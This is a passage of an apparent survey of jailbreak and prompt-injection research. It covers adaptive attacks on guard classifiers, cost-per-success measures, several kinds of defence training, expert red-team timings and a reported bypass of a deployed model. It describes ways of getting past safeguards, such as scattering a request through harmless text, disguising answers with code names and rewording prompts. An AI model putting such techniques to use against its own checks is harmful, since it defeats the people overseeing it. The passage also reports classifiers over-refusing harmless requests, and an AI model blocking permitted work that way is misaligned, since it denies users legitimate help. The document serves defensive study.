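Nasr and colleagues assume that the attacker has a great deal of computing power. They test whether a defence can be broken and deliberately leave aside how hard that is. This is normal in cryptography, where breaking a good cipher would take more computation than anyone can perform. They argue that a defence which fails after a day on a cluster of processors doesn't offer that kind of security. Their attacker also had information that a real one might lack, such as the classifiers' confidence scores. Against MELON on Llama, the search succeeded in 76% of scenarios without information about the defence and in 95% with full information.

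A defence that a determined attacker can break may still stop many other attackers. Nasr and colleagues call detectors "a useful—but limited—component of a broader defense strategy", because they block some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Their data also give some evidence that PIGuard makes attacks take more effort. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, the search needed a median of 13 queries to find its first success with no defence, 14 with Spotlighting and 46 with PIGuard. These medians leave out the scenarios in which the search failed, so they understate PIGuard's effect.

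Several evaluations from 2026 measure cost directly. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) points out that the usual rate counts a success on the first query the same as one that used the whole budget. *TRACE* (2026) divides the average effort spent per request, including failures, by the attack success rate:

cost per success = average effort per request / success rate.

*TRACE* scores a defence by dividing the number of queries an attacker needs per success with the defence by the number needed without it. If an attacker uses ten queries per request on average and succeeds on 50% of requests, each success takes 20 queries. If a defence raises the average to 30 queries and cuts the success rate to 25%, each success takes 120 queries, and the defence scores six.

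Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) answer Nasr and colleagues most directly in *Risk Under Pressure*. They argue that defenders should aim to make attacks require too much computation for realistic attackers, not to stop every attack. They measured how much computation an attack needed to succeed on half of 200 requests, with at most ten steps per request. For a version of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters, the average was about 400 trillion operations per request for GCG, 39 trillion for PAIR and 23 trillion for a set of ready-made templates. With GCG, attacking this model took 20 times as much computation as attacking a version with half a billion parameters, but with PAIR or the templates it took less than three times as much. Larger models therefore gained much less protection against readable attacks, such as PAIR and the templates, than against GCG's suffixes.

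A defence that makes one attack harder can make another easier. Extra safety training for a small Qwen3 model increased the resources PAIR needed by about 40%. But GCG reached a 50% success rate within ten steps on the safety-trained model, which it had never done on the original.

The cost argument works only if attacks are expensive enough to deter somebody, and in these experiments a full run of PAIR on 200 requests took only half an hour to an hour on one processor, or 9 to 18 seconds per request. Larger commercial models with more safeguards are a better test. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, defined as one that worked on more than 75% of requests in at least one of five dangerous fields. The estimate was about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found no universal jailbreak for Claude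 Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

They used only static attacks, though: 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 chosen by an experienced tester. Timm and colleagues warn that adaptive methods require far more resources but can be particularly effective against the most robust models, where static attacks stop making progress. The attacker's budget still matters for current models. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (2026), the most robust model, Gemini 4 Argon, resisted 87% of attacks when the attacker had 150 queries and 66% when it had the full budget.

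### Defences tested since 2025

In later tests of some of the same defences, attacks have succeeded less often. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) used six adaptive attacks on a small Qwen3 model. The average success rate was 32% without a defence, 28% with Spotlighting or Data Sentinel, 21% with MELON and 16% with prompt sandwiching. Averages can make a defence look better than it is, because a real attacker can choose the attack that works best. The strongest of the six succeeded 57.5% of the time without a defence and 27.5% of the time with prompt sandwiching, still a substantial reduction. But it was much less successful on the undefended model than Nasr and colleagues' search had been on theirs, so the test was probably less demanding.

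Some designers of new defences now test them against adaptive attacks. *AttriGuard* (2026) used an attack adapted from Nasr and colleagues' work, with 200 queries per scenario, and reports attack success rates of 6.56% on a Gemini model and 9.84% on a Llama model. A paper by He and colleagues reports rates between 0% and 10% on AgentDojo, under repeated adaptive queries, for models trained on a wider variety of injections. These rates are much lower than those for the 12 earlier defences, but they come from the defences' own designers. The designers of the 13 image defences that Tramèr and colleagues later broke had also run their own adaptive tests.

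A filter written in ordinary program code did better still in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026). An adaptive attacker made more than 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from models with nine arrangements of defences. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. Only the filter held. It checked each answer before the user saw it, and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The task suited such a filter because the developer knew in advance exactly which secrets had to stay hidden. A developer who wants to block dangerous advice cannot list it all in advance, and has to rely on a model to recognise it.

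## Experiments that train safeguards on generated text

A model learns to recognise dangerous advice mostly from examples, and people can't write examples in every wording an attacker might try. A developer can cover far more wordings by using a language model to generate thousands of rewordings to train on, much as PAIR uses one to rewrite refused requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion did this on a small scale when they used generated past-tense requests to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse others it hadn't seen.

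Researchers have tried four more ambitious approaches, which differ in what they generate and what they train.

| Approach | What a language model writes | What learns from it | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency training | Rewordings of answers | A guard model | A short extra round of training |
| Classifiers trained from rules | Requests and answers, plain and disguised | Guard models | Computation on every exchange |
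| Rapid response | Variants of an attack already seen | A guard model that checks prompts | Monitoring, and retraining after each new attack |
| Self-play | New attacks on the current defender | The model itself | Reinforcement learning with two players |

All four work well on text that resembles the training data. It is harder to judge how well they work on attacks that differ from that data, which are the ones developers have most reason to worry about.

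### Teaching a guard model to ignore wording

One guard model gave the refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 out of 1 but gave "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" only 0.41, so it labelled the first safe and the second unsafe. The example comes from *Guarding the Meaning*, in which Cristina Pinneri and Christos Louizos of Qualcomm measured how often this kind of inconsistency occurs and tried to reduce it through training.

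A small language model answered prompts from ToxiGen, a dataset about hate speech, and then reworded its own answers. It discarded any rewording that it classified as changing the meaning. Six open guard models scored every version. An answer counted as flipped if at least one rewording moved its score across 0.5, the border between unsafe and safe. Between 36% and 75% of the answers that a guard model had rated confidently unsafe (a score of 0.25 or less) flipped, compared with fewer than 1% of those rated confidently safe.

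Rewording therefore got unsafe-rated answers past the guard models far more often than it got safe-rated answers blocked. But the rates for unsafe answers are uncertain, since some are exactly 50%, 60% or 75%, which suggests there were few such answers. Nobody labelled the answers by hand, so some changed ratings may have corrected a mistake. The check that rewording preserved meaning was also weak. On a standard test of sentence similarity, people judged only 64% of the pairs that the checking model accepted to be close in meaning, although a stricter cut-off raised this figure. In one case, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and the score rose from 0.21 to 0.90. Those sentences don't mean quite the same thing, so a guard model might reasonably score them differently.

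The training needs no human labels. For each set of n rewordings with scores p₁ to pₙ, Pinneri and Louizos calculate one target score t and adjust the guard model to reduce the average distance from it:

loss = (|p₁ − t| + |p₂ − t| + … + |pₙ − t|) / n.

The choice of the target t matters a good deal. Suppose five wordings of an answer score 0.10, 0.12, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.90. The last score pulls the mean up to 0.29. Pinneri and Louizos instead choose t based on how the scores are skewed. If a few wordings look much safer than the rest, as here, they use a low target, such as the 25th percentile (0.12). If a few look much less safe, they use a high one, such as the 75th percentile. If the scores are roughly symmetric, they aim slightly below the middle. Using the mean produced even fewer flips, but partly by pushing all the scores towards "safe", and accuracy fell.

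The first column of figures in the table averages the flip rates for answers rated unsafe, ambiguous and safe, giving each group equal weight. Accuracy is measured on BeaverTails, a set of answers with human labels. For the last two columns, the researchers reworded answers in styles not included in the training, such as legalese and pirate talk.

| Guard model | Average flip rate | Accuracy | Unsafe answers flipped, new styles | Safe answers flipped, new styles |
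|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 45% → 25% | 72.5% → 74.5% | 58% → 37% | 6% → 10% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 51% → 18% | 68.7% → 72.0% | 85% → 27% | 13% → 17% |
| Granite Guardian 8B | 28% → 9% | 80.8% → 82.9% | 20% → 17% | 19% → 27% |
| Granite Guardian 2B | 28% → 15% | 79.9% → 79.8% | 27% → 17% | 49% → 30% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 30% → 16% | 47.7% → 49.1% | 42% → 18% | 10% → 4% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 35% → 7% | 48.0% → 49.1% | 55% → 25% | 12% → 10% |

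The average flip rate fell by about 58%, and accuracy rose slightly for five of the six models. Training helped less with the new styles, where flips among unsafe answers fell from 48% to 23% on average across the six models, compared with a fall from 52% to about 9% for familiar rewordings. Three of the models also became more likely to flip a safe answer to unsafe when its style was unfamiliar, which would mean more over-refusal.

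After consistency training, the smaller version of ShieldGemma gave much more consistent labels, but more than half of them were wrong. The training moves the scores for different wordings of an answer closer together, so if a guard model misjudges most wordings of a harmful answer, it learns to misjudge the rest.

Pinneri and Louizos studied ordinary variation in language and left deliberate attacks to future work. An attacker searches for a rewording that works rather than sampling at random, so a rate of 23% could still leave many such rewordings to find. The method takes little compute, though. It adjusts a small number of extra parameters on a single graphics processor, and the guard model needs no extra compute to run afterwards.

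### From written rules to training examples

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers get their labels from a written list of rules, which the company calls a constitution. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how the rules become training data. The list names kinds of content to block and kinds to allow. A cinema's list, for example, might block "revealing who the murderer is" and allow "describing the cast" and "comparing the film with the book".

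A language model without refusal training then writes many requests under each heading, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. Software translates the examples, paraphrases them, puts them into the form of known jailbreaks, and combines these changes. Each example takes its label from the heading it was written under, and its altered versions keep that label. The researchers add a large pool of ordinary harmless text and train two guard classifiers, one for prompts and one for answers. The answer classifier updates its result with every token and can stop the answer partway through. If the rules change, the developer can edit the list and generate new data.

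Leaving out the examples generated from the harmless headings cut the share of attacks detected by more than 40% at roughly the same false positive rate, even though the pool of ordinary text remained. Without those examples, the classifiers had less information about how to distinguish harmless text from harmful text. Larger classifiers, more data and more kinds of disguise also improved detection.

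More training data helped only if it was good. For a later version, Sharma and colleagues left out examples from an automated attacker because its supposedly harmless prompts were so close to the prohibited topics that they blurred the distinction between the two. They had also tried training a model itself to refuse successful attacks. In preliminary experiments, the refusals often failed to generalize, for example from ordinary text to code, which was one reason they turned to separate classifiers.

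To test a prototype safeguard, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that got detailed answers to all ten of its test questions about weapons of mass destruction. It invited 405 people, of whom about 183 actively took part, and estimates that they spent 4,700 hours trying. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. When answers had to be about as detailed as an unprotected model's, no report contained answers to more than five questions, and no participant got answers to more than six across all their reports.

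This was a large adaptive test, since participants could change their approach after every failure. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Anthropic's website. That is too much for a commercial chatbot, and a filter that blocks so many requests is also harder for attackers to get past.

Many of the better reports relied on rewording a question until it looked innocent, or on asking for very long answers. Sharma and colleagues think these tricks exploited the grading more than the classifiers, since a rambling answer could mention enough of the expected points to score well. In support of this, they sent a sample of the participants' prompts to a model with no safeguards, and only about 16% produced a sufficiently detailed answer. Apparently, the participants had often changed the question so much that even this model didn't give the information. Refusal training reduced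 the rate to 14%, the prompt classifier to 2%, and both classifiers together to 0.5%.

Partial answers might still help an attacker, and Sharma and colleagues offer a rough model of how much. Suppose a project has 50 steps, each of which succeeds 95% of the time with fully detailed advice and 50% of the time with half the detail. An attacker who matched the best participant would get full detail on 60% of steps and partial detail on the others, so the average chance per step would be

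0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77.

The chance of completing all 50 steps is then 0.77^50, or about two in a million, compared with 0.95^50, or about 8%, without the classifiers. The researchers present this only as an illustration. Real attackers can ask again after a mistake, which would make the difference smaller.

Anthropic tested the later version, which took less compute to run and refused far less, on 5,681 attacks built from disguises that were not in the training data. Some of the disguises were designed to get around classifiers. Fewer than 5% of the attacks succeeded, which is good evidence that the training generalized beyond its own examples. However, the attacks were prepared in advance, and all of them concerned ten questions about chemical weapons. Human testers never attacked this version. The 2025 paper's only adaptive test was of the earlier version, which refused too much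 to be usable.

The average refusal rate is low, but the classifiers wrongly block some users more often. They wrongly flagged 1.5% of the chemistry questions in one general exam and 26% of those in a harder, graduate-level one. In a sample of real conversations about chemistry, they blocked 3.4% on top of the 3.6% that the model already refused. Larger classifiers made fewer mistakes at the same level of protection, so Sharma and colleagues attribute the mistakes mainly to a limited understanding of chemistry.

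### Reading the answer with the prompt

*Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that further testing at Anthropic found two weaknesses in using separate classifiers for prompts and answers. An attacker could scatter pieces of a request through a long, harmless text and have the model put them together. An attacker could also ask the model to disguise its answer. For example, a cinema visitor might ask the assistant to call each character by the name of a flower, and the assistant might reply that the rose did it. A classifier that reads only the reply would lack the context to identify the rose as a character.

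Both kinds of attack tended to make the model less useful, but by very different amounts. On a set of hard science questions, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 32% under one such attack and 49% under another. The researchers saw this variation as a warning that someone might find an attack that reduces performance only slightly.

The remedy was an exchange classifier, which reads the prompt together with the answer as the model writes it. The flower names look harmless in the reply alone, but the prompt explains what they mean. A request split into pieces often becomes recognisable once the model starts to reassemble it. The attacker now needs wording that looks harmless both before and after the answer appears, so a lucky paraphrase of the question is less likely to be enough.

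Anthropic made the exchange classifier by giving its existing prompt classifier the answer to read as well, with no special training. This took 50% more compute than the older pair of classifiers, because a larger model now had to check every answer. Two later systems reduced the compute by screening every exchange first and passing only some to a larger classifier. One screened with a small classifier, which passed on about 10% of exchanges. The other used a linear probe, a simple formula applied to activations that the protected model has already computed, so it needs almost no extra compute. The probe passed on about 5.5% of traffic, and the final verdict combined its score with the larger classifier's. This combination worked better than two ordinary classifiers because the probe tended to make different mistakes from the larger classifier.

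Paid testers attacked all four systems, trying to get answers to eight questions. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, meaning attacks that got answers to more than five of the questions with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| System | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Added computing cost (older system = 100) | Production traffic refused |
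|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then larger one | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

These systems rarely refused, so the results fill a gap in the 2025 paper. The savings were also large, though partly due to newer models and better engineering.

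The security ranking is less certain because the counts are small. At the older system's rate, 226,000 queries would reveal about four vulnerabilities on average, and two or fewer about a fifth of the time. The difference between the last two systems could easily be due to chance. Together, the three newer systems had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, less than half the older system's rate, which is better evidence that reading the whole exchange helps. But Anthropic also changed the protected model, some of the questions and the prizes between rounds, and any of these could have affected the results.

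Four attacks on the older system got answers to all eight questions, as did one attack on the exchange classifier after 100 hours of work. No attack did so against the two later systems during the paid tests, but experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers, using automated tools and a lot of effort. One or two thousand hours of testing by contractors may therefore miss jailbreaks that a more skilled group can find.

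### Updating a filter after an attack

If some attacks will always get through, a developer can try to make each one work only briefly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested how much a filter could learn from a single example of an attack. Suppose a visitor gets the cinema's assistant to reveal an ending by disguising the question as a quiz. The developer later notices, has a language model write a thousand similar quizzes that ask for other secrets, and trains the filter on these and on ordinary questions.

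The researchers tried this with six kinds of attack, including PAIR, on three target models. They compared five ways to use the generated variants, such as turning them into search patterns or showing the most similar ones to the guard model as examples. Training the guard model further on the variants worked best. With one example of each kind of attack to start from, it reduced the success rate of new attacks of the same kind by 99.6%, and that of modified versions not included in the training by 93.6%.

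To isolate the effect of variety, the researchers kept the training set the same size but filled it with copies of the one observed attack. The success rate, averaged over the familiar and modified attacks, was about 12%, compared with 1.3% when the set contained generated variants. The choice of model to write the variants mattered less, as going from the weakest model to the strongest cut the success rate by about 40%, and the improvement wasn't steady.

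Search patterns did almost as well as training when tested on attacks of the same kind, but considerably worse on the modified versions, as expected of a filter that matches particular strings.

The protection came with little extra over-refusal, since Peng and colleagues set the filter's threshold to keep refusals of harmless queries at their previous rate. This result may slightly overstate the filter's performance, because the harmless queries used in training and testing came from the same collection of ChatGPT conversations. The researchers acknowledge that the guard model may partly have learned to recognise that collection.

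The modified attacks were also similar to the originals, such as the same trick with a different code. The experiment shows that a filter can generalise from one attack to its variants, but not that it would stop a new kind of attack. The attackers did not adapt to the updated filter either. Peng and colleagues warn that someone who knew how the system generated its variants might design an attack that exploits that process.

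Rapid response is meant to block new kinds of jailbreak after the first attack. Its value depends on how soon the developer notices a jailbreak, how fast it can retrain and release the filter, and how much harm occurs in the meantime. The update comes too late if one answer can cause a disaster, but if an attacker needs help over weeks, as OpenAI assumes for biological weapons, an update after a day or two could cut off most of that help. If nobody reports a fluent attack and no monitor catches it, the developer would not know to update the filter.

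### Training attacker and defender together

A developer can also generate attacks continuously and train the model itself on the ones that work. In *Lifelong Safety Alignment for Language Models* (2025), an attacking model improves against a fixed defender, then the defender trains to refuse the successful attacks, and the cycle repeats. Each model therefore trains against a fixed opponent. Two papers from the same year try to avoid this by training both models at once.

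In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) train a single model as both attacker and defender. The model rewrites a plain request as the attacker, then answers the rewritten version as the defender, without seeing the attacker's reasoning. A guard model decides which role wins. Harmless requests are an important part of the training, because a defender that saw only attacks could win by refusing everything. The attacker therefore also earns a reward for making a harmless request look suspicious enough to be refused.

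The researchers give a theoretical reason to expect this to work. In a simplified game, each answer has a score between −1 and 1, which the defender tries to maximize and the attacker tries to minimize. A plain refusal scores 0, and unsafe answers score below 0. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its strategy alone. If some prompt still led to an unsafe answer, the attacker would use that prompt, and the defender could do better by refusing it. The players would then not be at equilibrium, so at equilibrium every answer must score at least 0.

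The proof covers every possible prompt, but it holds only if training reaches an exact equilibrium, which Liu and colleagues agree is hard to reach. "Safe" also means whatever the scoring model rates as safe. If it rated a harmful answer as safe, that answer would count as a success for the defender, and training would do nothing to correct it.

In 14 tests of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, the method's largest reduction in attack success rate was 95%. Models trained this way also resisted attacks better than models trained on a fixed set of attacks. Some of the tests used conversations of several turns, while the training game had only one, so the protection probably extended somewhat beyond the kind of attack used in training.

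The attacks were 17.8% more varied than those of an attacker trained against an unchanging defender. That attacker had settled on a few themes, such as disinformation campaigns. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction*, however, a similar gain in variety didn't last.

In *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games*, Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) train the attacker and defender as two separate models. They argue that a single model that can write good attacks when told to is already unsafe, and that the two roles may interfere with each other, for instance if the attacker learns to refuse. The attacker succeeds only if it gets a helpful answer to a harmful request or an evasive answer to a harmless one. They reject a zero-sum game because the attacker could then win by making the defender produce gibberish.

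Two other features address problems in earlier experiments. A judge compares pairs of answers instead of scoring each one, because language models are more reliable at choosing the better of two. A prompt that no longer means the same as the original request can never win, which discourages changes in meaning.

Paulus and colleagues report that their defender kept or improved its general usefulness and resisted strong adaptive attacks better than earlier defended models. They trained only two small models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Their game keeps the attacker's text close to ordinary language, which makes it relevant to fluent attacks. However, the defender is not trained against suffixes, which the researchers would leave to a perplexity filter.

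Separate models require more memory and computation than a shared one, and all self-play requires more computation than training on a fixed list. *Be Your Own Red Teamer* (2026), which also uses one model as both attacker and defender, acknowledges this computational demand and a more basic limit. The variety of attacks still depends on the harmful requests that start the game and on what the underlying model can generate, so the defender gets no training against kinds of attack that the attacker never produces.

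It is still uncertain how far this protection extends. Paulus and colleagues tested their defender against adaptive attacks, but they chose the attacks themselves. A separate group might find stronger ones, as Nasr and colleagues did against Circuit Breakers.

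## Evidence from current and deployed systems

Most of the experiments on attacks and defences used small open models, or commercial models that are now obsolete. Newer models have had more safety training, and companies have added guard models and account monitoring, so the old success rates may no longer apply. Some researchers have checked by rerunning published attacks on newer models, and others have searched for attacks that work on those models.

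### Old attacks on newer models

Huang and colleagues tried 11 published attack methods on four Llama models and eight GPT models. They wrote 60 harmful questions, ten in each of six categories, and applied every method to every question. They judged the answers with a smaller, cheaper version of their JailMeter judge, which had agreed with their own labels on 95% of 330 answers. Attacks generally succeeded less often on newer models, most clearly within a single family.

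Attacks sometimes succeeded less often on small models than on large ones because the small models couldn't follow a complicated jailbreak and gave incoherent answers. Newer models are usually better at following instructions, which should have made these attacks work more often. Success rates fell anyway, which suggests that safety training improved. But these methods were public, and developers may have trained newer models on those particular attacks.

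*For Research Purpose Only* (He and Li, 2026) tested four earlier attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol, using 50 requests from AdvBench. Every attack had a success rate of 0%, whether judged by GPT-4 or by Llama Guard. GPT-4's 0% is stronger evidence, because GPT-4 tends to count failed attacks as successes, while Llama Guard misses many successful ones. With only 50 requests, a score of zero is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. AdvBench has also been public since 2023, so developers have had three years to learn what is in it.

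Comparing two editions of a benchmark is less reliable than rerunning the same attacks. Attacks raised the share of unsafe answers by 19.8 percentage points in an earlier edition of the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark and by 7.6 points in the 2026 edition. Maple and colleagues warn against reading this drop as progress, because the models, prompts, attacks and judge all changed. The new edition includes several large models on which the attacks had little or no effect. Among the smaller models, the average increase was still about 21 points, though this average covers only a few systems.

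### A fresh search against three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026), from the Italian Institute of Artificial Intelligence, tested three of Anthropic's models with newly generated attacks, using 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The first version, from June 2026, covered Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. The attackers were open models that do not refuse requests, which kept attacker refusals from lowering the results.

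Franco evaluated four kinds of attack. The first two, TAP and PAIR, revise their prompts in response to the target's replies. The third sends a single persuasive message, which the attacking model writes without feedback. The fourth applies six fixed transformations to the request, such as encoding its text. A first judge flagged possible successes, and five models from five companies then reviewed each flagged answer. Franco counted an answer as a jailbreak only if at least four of the five judged it harmful.

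| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAP | 8.52% | 5.02% | 8.75% |
| PAIR (only some kinds of request) | 7.66% | 4.70% | not run |
| Single persuasive message | 3.00% | 0.42% | 7.63% |
| Fixed transformations | 0.17% | 0.04% | not run |

These rates are per attempt, and an attempt means something different for each attack. For TAP, it is a whole search on one request, using several prompts, while for persuasion it is one message. For the fixed transformations, each request counts as six attempts, one per transformation. The transformations succeeded 80 times against Opus 4.8, so even if every success was on a different request, they worked on only about 1% of the requests.

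In 2024, TAP succeeded on 60% of 50 requests against Claude 3 Opus, with GPT-4 as the judge. Franco's stricter judging explains only part of the difference. Even if one vote in five had counted as a success, TAP's rate on Opus 4.8 would have been at most 21%. The lists of requests also differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest that Anthropic's models have become much harder to attack in this way.

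Adaptive attacks had the highest success rates, and Franco concludes that they account for most of the remaining weakness. However, just over half of TAP's successes against the two Fable models came at the first step, before the attacker had seen any reply from the target. Those successes came from writing and trying several fluent prompts, without using refusals to improve them.

The most surprising result is the rise in persuasion's success rate, from 0.42% on Fable 5 to 7.63% on Fable 5.1. The change of target model may not explain all of it, because Franco also replaced the attacker, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a newer 27-billion-parameter one. Franco argues that a better attacker should have raised all the rates by a similar amount, and notes that TAP's success on child-safety requests nearly halved. But the attacker's skill may matter more when it gets only one message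 than when it can try several. Franco also writes that the two models' TAP rates were identical once empty replies were excluded, but the study's own figures are 9.7% and 12.1%. Franco has not run the newer attacker on Fable 5, which would settle the question.

Empty replies also complicate the comparison. Opus 4.8 gave some reply to 91.0% of the TAP and persuasion attempts, Fable 5.1 to 76.4% and Fable 5 to 56.1%. Among attempts that got a reply, TAP succeeded 10.1% of the time against Opus 4.8 and 9.7% against Fable 5. Franco infers that Fable 5's advantage against TAP comes largely from declining to engage. Declining is still protection, since an attacker can't use an empty reply, but the success rates among attempts that got a reply exclude it.

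Among the judges, GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of the flagged answers and Gemini 3.8 Flash only 20.0%. The next table shows how the combined rate for TAP and persuasion depends on the number of votes required.

| Target | One vote | Three votes | Four votes | All five votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 10.39% | 8.68% | 5.76% | 1.37% |
| Fable 5 | 4.45% | 3.53% | 2.72% | 0.82% |
| Fable 5.1 | 9.91% | 9.35% | 8.19% | 4.11% |

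Fable 5 ranks best under every rule, but the order of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5.1 depends on the rule. The study's first version, *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026), required two of three judges to confirm an answer, and reported success rates of 11.5% for the strongest attack on Opus 4.8 and 6.1% for the strongest on Fable 5. One judge confirmed at least 99% of the answers it saw, so an answer usually needed only one vote from the other two. With the new panel, the two rates fell to 8.5% and 5.0%.

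The three models also failed on different kinds of requests. On cybersecurity, the combined rate was 9.24% for Opus 4.8, 0.28% for Fable 5 and 1.17% for Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 did worst on psychological manipulation, at 45.6%, and Fable 5 on misinformation, at 21.7%. This pattern fits Anthropic's published priorities, since the company gave Fable 5 unusually strict classifiers for cybersecurity. A developer that concentrates on the most dangerous subjects will look weaker when every request counts equally.

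Nobody has checked a large sample of the answers by hand. Franco read a small sample and found that about a fifth of the confirmed answers began like refusals but then supplied the material. A judge that read only the opening would have missed them. The study also leaves out the output filters and monitoring of a commercial product, which Franco expects would lower the rates. The panel did not review successes that the first judge had missed, which may make the reported rates too low.

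The attacks succeeded hundreds of times across the whole list of requests, so Franco's description of the models as "reliably breakable under sustained automated pressure" is true of the list as a whole. It fits poorly for an attacker with one particular request, who would have failed more than nine times in ten with the best of these attacks. The study did not measure how much repeating an attack would help.

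### How long experts need

Skilled attackers usually look for a universal jailbreak instead of a single answer. The time they need to find one is a more practical measure of a safeguard than a success rate on a fixed list. The UK AISI report from December 2025 gives times for two leading models released six months apart. A publicly known technique broke the first, but the second required a new one. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) compares subjects on one model. *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times article published under that title in The Star, gives a later figure for ChatGPT.

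| Model | Prohibited help | Expert time to a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| First leading model | Biological misuse | 10 minutes |
| Leading model six months later | Biological misuse | Over 7 hours |
| Model described by Davies | Biological misuse | About 5 hours |
| The same model | Other harmful requests | About 10 minutes |
| OpenAI's newest ChatGPT, spring 2026 | Hacking tips | About 6 hours |
| GPT-5.6, before launch | Cybersecurity | Often within hours |

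All of these times come from testers at the institute, who are among the best in the world, and UK AISI expects a novice to take far longer. Each time comes from one or a few attempts, so luck may explain some of the differences. But a rise from 10 minutes to over 7 hours is hard to attribute to luck, especially as the second model resisted the public techniques.

The gap between subjects on the same model matters about as much as the gap between models. UK AISI explains that developers build some monitors for a single kind of misuse and rely on refusal training for other kinds. Subjects with few legitimate uses are also easier to block without refusing legitimate users. Open-weight models remain much easier to attack, by a factor of 15 according to Davies.

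More capable models did not have better safeguards in UK AISI's data. In a public contest with human attackers, a model's score on a difficult science exam explained only about 10% of the variation in its robustness. This seems to conflict with the finding by Panfilov and colleagues that more capable targets resisted automated attackers better. The difference may arise because people find weaknesses that automated methods miss, and because a weak monitor may fail to read a language or code that a capable model understands. UK AISI attributes most of the variation to the effort companies put into their defences.

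Until 2026, the institute had found a universal jailbreak for every system it tested. Fable 5 may be the first exception. Anthropic reports, on behalf of outside testers as well as its own, that the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its staff spent thousands of hours testing the model's safeguards around its launch and had found no universal jailbreak. Anthropic also concedes that many users found the safeguards too broad, so some of the protection came from blocking harmless requests. Its classifiers for Fable 5.1 wrongly block fewer requests than Fable 5's did at launch, and Anthropic has found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity, the top level of a scale it is drafting.

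Bug bounties produce much larger figures because the totals include the time of everyone who fails. According to UK AISI's *Boundary Point Jailbreaking*, human testers spent more than 3,700 hours on Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers and found one fully successful attack. An expert might need less time, because most of those hours may have come from people with little chance of succeeding.

Automated searches can miss jailbreaks that experts find. The research group FAR.AI, in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that an attacker using its collection of known techniques would have to spend more than $14,000 to find a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, if one exists. Timm and colleagues found none for the older Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 either. Yet UK AISI's testers, who had more information and could adapt to what they learned, found universal jailbreaks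 for GPT-5.6 in every round. The $14,000 is therefore a minimum only for attackers using FAR.AI's collection, and someone with a better method might spend far less.

### Responding to a bypass

In February 2026, AISI published an automated attack that had succeeded against classifiers deployed by Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute thinks that improving the classifiers may not be enough, because a classifier that examines one exchange at a time can't detect that the exchange is part of a search for a successful attack. It recommends "batch-level" monitoring, which looks for suspicious patterns across many exchanges, together with several layers of defence.

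An attacker who keeps trying different messages until one gets through leaves a pattern of blocked messages. The operator can use that pattern to suspend the account before the search succeeds, without knowing in advance what the successful message will look like. Fluent wording is then much less useful to the attacker, because the operator is judging the pattern of attempts instead of the wording.

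The institute ran its tests on accounts that the companies had agreed not to ban. It expects that the repeated flags would probably have led to a ban on an ordinary account. The result is therefore strong evidence about the classifiers but weaker evidence about the whole system around them. Both companies have since added defences against the attack.

For accounts that it considers higher risk, OpenAI has GPT-6 Astra refuse a wider range of cybersecurity requests and lets its monitors examine more context. OpenAI also reports that the model resists jailbreaks better than GPT-5.6 Sol over long tasks. Treating a small group more strictly can reduce over-refusal for everyone else, if the company assigns accounts to that group correctly.

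A bypass of Fable 5 shows how disruptive even a minor finding can be. Anthropic describes the events in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It released the model on June 9, and researchers at Amazon found a way to get it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. On June 12, after learning of their report, the US government placed export controls on the model. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access resumed the next day.

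While access was suspended, Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration. The bypass therefore defeated a safeguard but gave an attacker little new capability. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless coding requests. The 99% figure applies to one known technique, as does the 0% that OpenAI reported after fixing a known jailbreak of GPT-5.6.

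### Misuse outside the laboratory

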